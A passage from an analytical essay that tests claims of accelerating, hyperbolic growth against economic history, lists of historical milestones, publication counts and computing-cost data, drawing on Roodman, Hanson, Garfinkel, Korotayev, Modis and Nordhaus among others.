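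| Period | Output at the end, billions of 1990 dollars | Actual growth per year | Growth under the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 78 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 1 to 1000 | 120 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 274 | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 397 | 0.19% | 0.36% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 741 | 0.52% | 0.47% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1,128 | 0.84% | 0.63% |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2,767 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
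| 1913 to 1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950 to 1970 | 13,751 | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| 1970 to 1990 | 27,133 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 1990 to 2010 | 53,704 | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| 2010 to 2019 | 73,640 | 3.5% | 6.5% |

The equation fits the general shape of the data over a range of almost fifty thousand to one, which is impressive for such a simple model. But actual growth was slower than the equation predicts for about seventeen centuries, then faster for nearly three, and has been slower again since 1990.

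Roodman tested this by fitting the equation only to the data before a given date and simulating the next step many times. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four data points since 1990 were surprisingly low. If the equation were right, the surprises would be scattered at random, but they come in runs. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past, and that the model is too rigid to accommodate an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

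The recent shortfall matters most for the date. A blow-up in 2047 with an exponent of 1.55 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, nearly twice the actual rate. Starting from the actual rate, the same exponent would put the blow-up at around 2070. The date also recedes as new data arrive. With the series cut off in 2000, the median was 2031, so nineteen more years of history pushed it back by sixteen. (With DeLong's output figures up to 2000, it was 2022, which has already passed.)

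Total output is population multiplied by income per person, and the model fits income per person much worse than it fits total output. In the typical simulation, income per person reaches infinity before 6000 BCE. The good fit for total output therefore depends a lot on population, particularly in the early millennia.

Roodman gives a theoretical reason not to dismiss the equation. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If all four double, output quadruples, because twice the inputs are used twice as well. Reinvestment also quadruples, so each input grows from 2 to 6 in the next generation, and output rises from 4 to 36. Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. If output instead affects the growth of all four, steady growth is almost impossible,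 and the economy either explodes or decays.

For Roodman, the puzzle is why income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Charles Jones's answer is that a growing population supplies a growing number of researchers. Roodman objects that American population growth has fallen from 2.9 to 0.7 per cent a year since the 1820s. But this objection assumes that researchers are a constant share of the population, and their share has risen a great deal.

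Roodman does not expect infinite output either. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He reads the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might spike or plunge.

### A few exponential eras

Hanson described the same history using exponentials instead of a hyperbola. In this account, several economies exist side by side, each growing at its own constant rate. The fastest starts out too small to notice but eventually outgrows the rest, and the growth rate of total output rises toward its rate. Hanson fitted two versions of this idea to DeLong's output series, after replacing the oldest population figures. The first adds four exponentials. The second, which Hanson prefers, uses three and lets the transitions be sudden or gradual.

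| Era | Doubling time, four exponentials | Doubling time, three exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The average error was 1.8 per cent with four exponentials and 1.7 per cent with three, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. This comparison somewhat favours Hanson's models, because each has eight adjustable numbers for 54 data points, while a hyperbola has two or three. A better test is to fit a model to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. When fitted only to the years up to 1900, the four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and Hanson's preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

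The preferred version also fits the years since poorly. It has the transition to the industrial era still under way, with the new economy overtaking the old one only in 2020, so the doubling time should be falling from about 15 years to 6. In Roodman's data, the doubling time rose instead, from 15 years after 1950 to 19 years after 2000.

Hanson had hardly any evidence for the hunting era. He used two population figures from before 10,000 BCE, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BCE. The second comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, but Roodman found that multiplying Weiss's own figures for inhabited area and density gives 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed there was a mistake. Half a million falls almost exactly on an exponential, whereas 9.65 million would mean there were more people then than in 10,000 BCE. In *Testing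 My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the data on the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

In the three-exponential version, each era grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the pattern repeats, the next era would have a doubling time of one to three weeks, and Hanson thought it could begin within a century. By the December 2000 version of the paper, he was suggesting a doubling time measured in days. Two or three transitions are a very small sample for such a forecast, but the model shows that one can reject hyperbolic growth without expecting steady growth.

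### Can the early data show any acceleration?

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the claim that, until the twentieth century, the economic growth rate was roughly proportional to the level of output. Garfinkel found the evidence for such a long, smooth acceleration weak. Everyone agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, so a regression that includes those centuries will show faster growth at higher levels of output, whatever happened earlier. Garfinkel therefore thought that Kremer's main regressions showed only that the growth rate had increased.

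Kremer's theory differs from others in predicting that growth was already accelerating before industrialization, but the figures for that period are mostly guesswork. Garfinkel gathered studies that use radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites to trace ancient populations. They suggest that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions, which looks more like a series of episodes than a smooth curve.

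Garfinkel considers Hanson's sequence of exponentials the neatest alternative to hyperbolic growth, but not the most likely one. Growth within each era may have been irregular, staying below a rough maximum until a change such as industrialisation raised that maximum.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested the quadratic law, in which the growth rate is proportional to output. That law sets the exponent B to 1, but output reaches infinity in finite time for any B above zero, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule out B = 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this criticism.

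Roodman also complained that hardly anyone in this debate says what would count as a bad fit. A curve plus an unspecified error term fits any data, since any discrepancy can be attributed to the errors. To test a model, one has to specify how the errors should behave and then check whether they do. Kremer did this, so Roodman thought the criticism of Kremer's regressions was overdone. But Roodman accepted that growth may well have sped up in episodes, and that these may all be over. He also granted that, with data this bad, elaborate statistics might not reveal more than informal argument.

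Garfinkel seems to be right on the central point. In the table above, output grew no faster in the first millennium than in the ten thousand years before it, though the equation predicts growth more than three times as fast. The best evidence that growth accelerated before industrialization is the faster growth after 1000, which depends on a handful of Maddison's estimates. An exponent of 0.55 describes how much growth has sped up overall since 10,000 BCE, but no one has observed growth following that pattern within each period.

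Roodman pointed out that if each of Hanson's eras grows a hundred times faster than the last, a few more eras would bring doubling times down to seconds, and an endless series would take output to infinity in finite time. Hanson doubted that many more eras could occur before growth hit physical limits. Garfinkel thought that two past jumps in the growth rate make at least one more quite likely, though less certain than the fitted hyperbola implies.

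Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the same discussion, agreed that the data are not enough to tell whether growth was accelerating before industrialization. He suggested that world growth changes suddenly when a small group grows much faster than everyone else, with no visible effect on the total until the group makes up a large part of the world. For example, an automated sector that doubled every year or two would add about five percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and about ten a year or two later. If so, the next acceleration would be hard to predict from world output.

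### Why growth stopped accelerating

World output grew by 4.8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1970, faster than in any other period in the table. Growth then fell to about 3.4 per cent and stayed there. Part of the post-war boom came from poorer countries, such as Japan, catching up with richer ones by adopting existing methods. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. The rise in world growth after 1870 is therefore poor evidence that discovery was speeding up at the same pace.

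The blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on a conversation with Christiano, attributes the end of the acceleration to a break in the loop between population and technology. Technology began to improve faster than population could grow, and families later chose to have fewer children, so the extra output went into higher incomes and machines. A tractor can replace several farm workers but can't invent anything, so wealth no longer produced inventors as it had before.

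Models in which ideas get harder to find support this account. As Davidson explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, even steady growth in these models requires an exponentially growing population, so they are consistent with the fact that growth in the leading economies has not risen since 1880. The same models produce faster-than-exponential growth when more output leads to more people. They therefore cover both the long acceleration and its end, which neither Roodman's equation nor Hanson's eras can do without additions.

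Alexander's version probably overstates how complete the break was, because rich societies still turn money into researchers by paying for universities and laboratories, even if they no longer do it by having children. Christiano also suggests that total output stayed on trend through the Industrial Revolution, and that growth only shifted from adding people to raising incomes. This is hard to reconcile with the run of high values Roodman found between 1820 and 1913.

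If greater wealth no longer produces more inventors, machines that can do research would restore that link. Alexander's claim depends on such machines existing. Even then, as with the artificial researchers in Charles Jones's equation, growth would speed up only if the extra research outweighed the growing difficulty of finding ideas. We can't tell from historical output data whether it would, because people did all the research in the period the data covers.

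Economists have a closer measure of technology than total output. Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital, and growth theory normally assumes that it rises exponentially. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that it rises by constant amounts instead, so the percentage growth rate falls as the level goes up. Over the longer run the steps became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and growth followed a straight line in between. This is the same kind of history as Hanson's, with straight lines in place of exponentials. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, repeated the analysis across countries and periods and again found strong evidence against exponential growth. They added that professional forecasts also follow the additive pattern. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the research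 equation.)

Productivity that rises in a straight line has a feedback exponent of zero, far below the 2 of the quadratic law. Knowledge could still be adding to its own growth, with diminishing returns cancelling the effect. But anyone who predicts a blow-up from economic data has to explain why productivity, the measure closest to technology, shows so little sign of one.

Nordhaus looked for such signs in a paper he first circulated in 2015. If computers were about to set off explosive growth, they would have to substitute easily for other inputs, and ordinary statistics should already show it coming. For example, productivity growth should be speeding up, and capital should be taking a rising share of income. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not accelerated, and most of the other tests also failed. Nordhaus concluded that an economic singularity was not near. The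 tests use data from before the current generation of AI systems, and if Christiano is right about how new sectors grow, they would detect a take-off only once the new sector was already large.

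## Lists of historical milestones

Economic statistics cover a few centuries at most. To look further back, some researchers list major turning points, from the origin of life to the computer. They plot the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* made this kind of chart famous under the title "Countdown to Singularity".

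The lists of milestones cover up to ten billion years, and a hyperbola fits them more closely than it fits population or output. How much the close fit tells us about history depends on how people choose the events.

### Two lists of turning points

Kurzweil drew one version of the chart from a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined 302 dates from 13 lists. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a set from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and 25 milestones from the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis left out Boyer's last two milestones, which were future events in which humans devastate the environment and then disappear. Modis added a thirteenth list of his own, partly because Sagan's was the only one of the other twelve that dealt with the twentieth century, and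 its calendar format made the dates imprecise.

Modis then sorted the 302 dates into time bins that get longer the further back they go. He chose the widths so that each bin held one cluster of events, and these clusters became 28 "canonical" milestones. One milestone, for example, combines the steam engine with the French and American revolutions, and another combines modern physics with the car and the aeroplane.

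Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a second list at almost the same time. It has 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc and the spread of global information networks in 1991. According to Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), neither man knew of the other's work.

### Exponential or hyperbolic

Kurzweil calls the acceleration in these charts exponential, but Korotayev argues that it is hyperbolic. To show this, he followed Panov in converting each wait between milestones into a rate, so that a wait of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year. When only the vertical scale is logarithmic, the plotted rate still curves upwards, as a hyperbola does. The plot becomes a straight line when the horizontal axis shows the time left before a blow-up date, also on a logarithmic scale.

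Korotayev then searched for the blow-up date that gave the best fit. In his equations, y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. R², calculated here on logarithmic scales, is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for.

| List | Best-fitting equation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 | 0.9991 |

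Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev drops them and writes y = C/(t* − t), with C around 2. The formula gives one milestone per billion years at two billion years before the blow-up at t*, one per millennium at two thousand years before, and one per century at two hundred years before.

Korotayev is right that the curve is hyperbolic in calendar time, but the word "exponential" fits if one counts milestones instead of years. In the exponential Modis fitted, each wait between milestones is a bit less than half as long as the one before: 13.4 years, then 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. Because these waits add up to less than 26 years, the hyperbola goes to infinity at a finite date.

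In both lists the rate of milestones follows the quadratic law, whereas for world population the total does, a difference that Bellina and colleagues stress. Korotayev acknowledges it but thinks that the two curves describe one process. He cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that population grew roughly 2.5- to 2.8-fold between one of Panov's human milestones and the next, while the time between milestones shrank by about the same factor. Kremer's mechanism would produce this pattern if every milestone improved technology by the same percentage, but so would any two hyperbolas with the same blow-up date, whatever drives them. Whenever the time left before that date falls to a third, both curves triple. Fomin's result therefore adds little to the fits themselves.

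### What Korotayev takes the date to mean

Taken literally, the equation for Modis's list implies about one milestone a year by late 2026, each on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Korotayev instead reads the blow-up date as a sign that a very long pattern of acceleration is ending, after which change gradually slows down. He compares this to world population, which stopped following its hyperbolic curve long before the blow-up date, and he thinks the rate of milestones also began to slow some decades before 2027.

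He therefore disagrees with Akop Nazaretyan, a writer on "Big History" (history that starts with the Big Bang), who expected the speed of evolution to approach infinity around the middle of this century. Korotayev points out that Panov's calculation from the same list had given a date of 2004, and that Panov soon began studying the slowdown of science and technology. Sergey Grinchenko, using another list, had arrived at 1981 and also expected a slowdown afterwards. An interview in HSE University's *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania* puts the singularity in 2018 and forecasts a second one for 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

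The lists do little to support Korotayev's reading, which is more cautious than Kurzweil's. His hyperbola fits both lists up to their last entries, so it contains no turning point. His evidence for a slowdown comes instead from population data and from studies of economic and technological growth.

### A made-up list

Suppose someone compiles a list by picking dates at even steps on a logarithmic scale, two steps to each power of ten, regardless of what happened then. The events happened 10,000 years ago, then 3,162, 1,000, 316, 100 and so on. The first three gaps are 6,838, 2,162 and 684 years. Each gap is 68 per cent of the earlier event's age, because the next event is always 31.6 per cent as old.

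On Kurzweil's chart, these events form a perfect straight line. In Korotayev's form, the rate is 1.46 divided by the event's age, a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1 that fits them with an R² of 1. The rate becomes infinite when the age is zero, which is the day the compiler made the list. Someone who made a list by the same rule in 1500 would have found that the rate became infinite in 1500.

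People who compile lists of milestones don't choose dates this mechanically, but the results are much the same. The next table uses some of Modis's milestones, with ages in years before 2000.

| Milestone | Age | Wait until the next | Wait as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 34% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
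| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 46% |
| The wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Steam engine | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Modern physics, car, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

For every milestone Korotayev used except the last, the wait is between 34 and 75 per cent of the age. A spread that small is almost invisible on a chart whose scales run from tens of years to billions.

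The waits can't be far above or below the line. A wait can't be longer than the event's age, because the next event has already happened. It could be much shorter if two great events were close together, but compilers tend to merge such events into one. Modis did this deliberately by choosing his bins so that each would contain one cluster. His bins are also longer further back in time, which pushes the milestones towards even spacing on a logarithmic scale.

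People have good reason to choose events this way, because the further back we look, the less detail we know and the more a single entry has to cover. A century is a long time in modern history, but geologists can't date most events from 400 million years ago to the nearest century. Modis himself raised a version of this objection in a 2012 book chapter, which he quotes at length in Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will in a thousand years. He granted that recent events stand out and old ones fade, and that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern".

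He replied that the greatest milestones survive the passage of time, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too recent for anyone to have forgotten the main events. This answers the worry about forgetting, but someone compiling a list must still decide how many milestones to divide the remembered events into, and could list two or ten for the twentieth century.

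In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024), Korotayev ran into the problem himself when he applied his method to the phases of the early universe, where change slowed down after the Big Bang. He obtained an R² of 0.999996 but conceded that the correlation "seems too good". Each phase lasted so much longer than everything before it that its length nearly equalled the time from the Big Bang to its end, so dividing 1 by that length produces a hyperbola whatever the data. Korotayev measured time to the middle of each phase, which is about half its length, so the constant in the equation had to be close to the 0.549 he obtained.

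Korotayev does not concede this about the lists of life and human history. He suggests testing them differently, by numbering the events and checking whether the time to the singularity changes by the same factor at every step, but the made-up list would pass that test too.

History may still have accelerated. But a list of milestones would look like this whether or not growth was hyperbolic, so we can't use it to determine which growth law applied.

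### Do the lists agree independently?

Korotayev had many complaints about the events, dates and descriptions in both lists. He started to take them seriously only when he saw that Modis and Panov, working separately, had produced nearly the same equation. Their reference lists have no source in common. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists and nine more were translations into Russian. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and most don't match.

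The two compilers chose different events as important, but their lists give the same curve. The curve must therefore depend mostly on how they spaced the events. Two people who space events roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale will get a hyperbola without consulting each other. If they had chosen the same events, that would have been good evidence that those events stand out for some objective reason.

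For human history, the lists are also less independent than their sources suggest. Both contain farming, early cities and writing, the age of Buddha and the Greeks, the fall of Rome and the rise of Islam, the printing press, industrialisation, and something around 1950. These are the standard divisions of world history, familiar to any educated person in Geneva or Moscow. (Kurzweil's version is no third witness, since it uses Modis's data. Korotayev could not trace the source of another of Kurzweil's charts.)

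The agreement on the date looks more impressive, since the fitted blow-ups are only two years apart. Both fall after the last event, which is no surprise because every list has to stop before its author writes it, and the made-up list has this property as well. This does not explain why both also fall some 25 years or more after the lists were made.

The fitted date of the blow-up depends only on the last few milestones, not on the billions of years of earlier data. Moving the blow-up from 2000 to 2029 adds 29 years to the time left at every event, which is an increase of less than 1 per cent for the invention of writing. Even the last few milestones constrain the date weakly. With Modis's dates, any blow-up between 2000 and 2100 gives an R² of at least 0.998. The best fit is as late as 2029 largely because the last wait in the table is unusually long, at 45 years out of a possible 50. Without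 that wait, the best-fitting date is within ten years of 2000.

Panov's last interval is almost the same, from 1950 to 1991. Both lists have an entry for the middle of the twentieth century and another for the 1990s with nothing in between, which explains much of the agreement between their dates. Modis's twentieth-century milestones came mainly from his own list. Korotayev now says of the matching dates, including von Foerster's 2026, that "there is a very high degree of coincidence here".

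### Modis's peak and his forecasts

Modis never accepted that his list pointed to a Singularity. He assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and that all 28 milestones are equally important. The complexity each milestone adds is then proportional to 1 divided by the time until the next, which is the quantity Korotayev calls the rate. Modis therefore calculated complexity from the dates of the milestones and did not measure it.

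Modis fitted two curves to these values, using the milestone's number in place of the date. One was the exponential described above, and the other was the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve. He preferred the logistic because he expected complexity to limit its own growth eventually, as when a network has too many connections to adapt. The bell-shaped curve peaked at milestone 27.89, or about 1990. The logistic fitted slightly better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 for the exponential. Because the bell-shaped curve is symmetrical, he concluded that the universe has roughly 15 billion years left.

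The preference for the logistic curve rests on the most recent data point, the 45-year wait. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, notes that the two curves describe the rest of the data about equally well. Korotayev's 2029 date and Modis's peak both depend on that same interval. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise notes that the whole series could be either the first half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity.

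Modis at least made forecasts that could fail:

| Source of forecast | Next milestones after the Internet |
|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| Logistic curve | 2033, 2078, 2146 |

(In 2002 he had given the logistic dates as 2038, 2083 and 2152. The difference seems to be that he then counted from 2000, and later from the Internet milestone in 1995.)

Modis found that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential model had appeared and considered his logistic forecast confirmed. He suggested that the milestone forecast for 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. In 2025, however, he decided that AI had already become a milestone in 2023, 28 years after the Internet. The logistic model had predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential model about 13. The logistic forecast was closer, and Modis had named a plausible candidate,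 but the milestone came ten years earlier than forecast, and Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone.

Modis refitted the curve to 14 milestones in human history, from the control of fire to AI, using 128 dates, 25 of which came from ChatGPT. He again sorted the dates into bins that are longer for older periods. The new curve puts the next milestone at 2050 to 2052 and the one after that at 2085 to 2092. The peak moves to around 2015, about three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI. In both 2002 and 2025, the peak fell just before the latest milestone on the list. When Modis applied his method to Richard Coren's list of 13 events, the midpoint came out around 1860, which he called exceptionally good agreement with 1990, given how few events the list contained.

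Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, repeats the forecast for about 2050 but calls the milestone method a "heuristic indicator" and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. Until the next milestone arrives, nobody can use his definition to calculate how much complexity AI has added.

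## Direct measurements of recorded knowledge and computing power

Counting scientific papers, stored bytes or calculations per second does not require judging which events matter, as compiling a list of milestones does. Some of these counts also go back far enough to show how growth rates changed. But the amount of knowledge in a paper or a byte can range from none to a great deal.

### Scientific publications

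Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered this kind of counting, began publishing on the growth of science in 1951. He described the growth as exponential, and early studies put the doubling time of the scientific literature at about 15 years. But in 1963 he proposed that the curve was logistic and would level off as science approached the limits of its capacity.

Some such limit is hard to avoid, because the number of papers has grown mostly because the number of authors has. Fanelli and Larivière followed over 40,000 scientists who started publishing between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for co-authorship, they found that papers per scientist had not increased and had mostly fallen. If one person in a thousand were a researcher, and the number of researchers grew by 5 per cent a year while the population grew by 0.9 per cent, everyone would be a researcher in less than two centuries.

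Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, looked for signs of levelling off in four databases of publications, the earliest of which starts in 1665. They used the accumulated total of publications, which corresponds to a stock in the growth equations. Three of the databases start in 1800 or later, so they filled the gaps with statistical estimates, which makes the early figures less certain. They then estimated from the data when the growth rate had changed.

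| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1675 to 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| 1815 to 1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| 1952 to 2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

A single exponential for the whole period grows by 4.10 per cent a year and doubles every 17.3 years, close to the early estimates.

The growth rate of publications changed in steps, one of which was a decrease. Between 1952 and 2018, the number of publications grew about 26-fold, at a roughly constant rate. Under the quadratic law, the growth rate would have risen continuously, and starting from 5 per cent in 1952, the number of publications would have become infinite around 1972.

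The same figures give a rough estimate of the feedback exponent. Comparing the first period with the last gives 1.06, which is barely above the value of 1 for exponential growth and would put a blow-up more than three centuries away. Comparing the second period with the last gives 0.98, which implies no blow-up.

Bornmann and colleagues compared one exponential with one logistic curve, but did not test a hyperbola. The exponential fitted better for all publications together and for the life sciences, while the logistic fitted slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. Exponentials with several different growth rates fitted far better than either. The total number of publications therefore showed no clear sign of Price's ceiling up to 2018.

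British publications grew even less regularly, by 7.7 per cent a year before 1805, 2.6 per cent in the 1940s, 8.7 per cent between 1959 and 1983, and 6.4 per cent after that. Bornmann and colleagues link such changes to industrialisation, depressions and wars, but did not test these explanations. Some of the changes may come from the records themselves. In one field, the growth rate jumps from 3 to 23 per cent a year between 1793 and 1810, which Bornmann and colleagues do not explain. The choice of database and years also matters. An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz found growth of only 2.96 per cent a year from 1980 to 2012 in one of the four databases.

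### Bytes, papers and patents

Digital information has grown much faster than the scientific literature. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) estimated the combined capacity of the world's devices between 1986 and 2007.

| Capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 18 months | 15,000-fold |
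| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 34 months | 180-fold |
| Storage | 23% | 40 months | 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 12 years | 3.4-fold |

Hilbert and López call the growth rates of these capacities "clearly exponential" in a passage that Mother Jones (2011) reprinted. But an average growth rate over 21 years cannot show whether growth was exponential, because any growing quantity has an average growth rate.

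At the post-war rate that Bornmann and colleagues found, the number of scientific publications would have grown less than threefold in the same 21 years. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on computing research goals, reports a similar gap in computer science, where storage and processing capacity doubled every 18 months while the field's literature doubled every five years.

Bytes are a poor unit of knowledge because their number depends mostly on the format. A minute of high-definition video takes up more space than the complete works of Shakespeare. Hilbert and López assumed that every file was compressed as tightly as possible, in order to count information and not just data. Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps* noted this distinction. Compression shrinks each file, but a thousand copies of one film still count a thousand times in a measure of capacity. Hilbert and López estimated that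 the DNA in one human adult holds about 40 times as many bits as all the world's devices did in 2007, but nearly all of that DNA is the same sequence repeated in trillions of cells.

Papers are a closer measure of knowledge, but researchers can split one result into several papers, and fields differ in how much they put into each. Patents vary just as much in what they contain, yet a patent on a new razor handle counts the same as one on the transistor. Patent counts also leave out mathematical theorems, which nobody can patent.

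Counting unequal units distorts the growth law only if their average content changes as the stock grows. Suppose the thousandth paper adds a thousandth as much as the first, and the millionth adds a millionth as much. Knowledge then grows as the logarithm of the number of papers, so an exponentially growing literature produces only linear growth in knowledge. If each paper instead adds an amount proportional to the number before it, knowledge grows as the square of the number of papers, so it grows exponentially at twice the literature's rate.

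If the number of papers grows exponentially, knowledge can grow hyperbolically only if the knowledge in each paper rises so steeply that the total becomes infinite after a finite number of papers. So the publication record is not evidence for a blow-up, even if we assume that recent papers are much better than older ones.

### Knowledge as the structure of citations

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge does not explode but increases linearly over time*, tried to measure knowledge separately from the number of papers. Their preprint, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, treats publications as points in a network and citations as the links between them. Its knowledge quantification index measures how much the links reduce uncertainty compared with the same points in isolation. A well-organised network scores higher than a loose one of the same size.

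They applied the index to 213 million publications with 1.76 billion citations, and to 7.6 million American patents. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index grew roughly linearly from 1920, the first year with enough citations to calculate it. The same was true of most of the 292 subjects they examined, except that the line occasionally changed slope. About 9 per cent of publications accounted for 91 per cent of the total. These results resemble Rescher's rule, under which exponentially growing investment produces first-rate findings only at a slow, steady rate.

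Wang and colleagues also ran the index on artificial networks. In two standard kinds of random network, it grew linearly while the number of points grew exponentially. They regard this as a sign that linear growth is a universal pattern in real networks. But the points in a random network contain no knowledge, so the linear growth found for science may largely come from an index that grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

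The index doesn't always grow logarithmically with size, though. It grew much faster in highly regular networks. The number of patents and their index both grew only about linearly, but that series covers just 20 years, too few to distinguish between growth laws.

Their other evidence comes from 61 conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The time from stating a conjecture to proving it did not change significantly, and they infer from this that knowledge has grown steadily. This does not follow, because the average wait for a proof doesn't depend on how many theorems mathematicians prove each year. The list also leaves out every conjecture that is still open.

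Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the index is new and not yet widely accepted, and that it does not account for the publications' content. Their study supports the claim that the number of papers is a bad measure of knowledge more strongly than the claim that knowledge grows linearly.

### A century and a half of computing

Computing power is easier to define, because a calculation is a specific task. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) collects prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation and mechanical adding machines to supercomputers. Its unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Between 1850 and 2006, computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by a factor of about seven trillion, or 19 per cent a year. The next table gives Nordhaus's estimates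 for shorter periods, with continuously compounded rates.

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over a century |
| 1945 to 1955 | 45% | 18 months |
| 1955 to 1965 | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965 to 1975 | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975 to 1985 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985 to 1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995 to 2006 | 61% | 14 months |

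Nordhaus was most surprised by the sudden change during the Second World War, which he dated statistically to around 1944. Before that, mechanical calculators improved so slowly that the 0.6 per cent rate is indistinguishable from zero. Afterwards, the rate of improvement fell for three decades, more than tripled, and then slipped again. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

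The post-war figures fit the quadratic law poorly. Computing power per dollar increased about ten billion-fold between 1950 and 2000, so under that law its growth rate should have increased ten billion-fold too. The rate rose by only about a third, from 45 to 61 per cent. This corresponds to a feedback exponent of about 1.01 and implies a blow-up in the 2120s. If the comparison starts before 1945, the exponent is about 1.18 and the blow-up should have come around 2010. The predicted date moves by more than a century depending on whether one treats the arrival of electronic computers as part of a smooth curve.

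The series also has measurement problems. Nordhaus regarded its figures from before 1945 as subject to large errors. Early machines could do little more than add, so he joined measurements of addition speed to later tests that use much harder tasks. For 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar improved by 24 per cent a year on one standard test and by 38 per cent on another. Errors of this size could explain some of the ups and downs between decades, but not the jump in the 1940s.

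### Four curves for six technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested directly whether such growth is exponential. They used data by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee on information storage, transmission and computation, with one series for performance and one for performance per dollar in each case. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, and they include technologies such as punch cards and single telegraph-era cables. Nagy and colleagues kept only the devices that had set a new record when they appeared, and fitted four curves:

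- a single exponential
- two exponentials that join at one break
- a double exponential, as Kurzweil had proposed
- a power-law curve, which is a hyperbola when the feedback exponent is above 1

In all six series, the best-fitting feedback exponent for the power-law curve was above 1 by a statistically significant margin, so Nagy and colleagues could reject the single exponential. They could also reject it in favour of two exponentials with a break between them.

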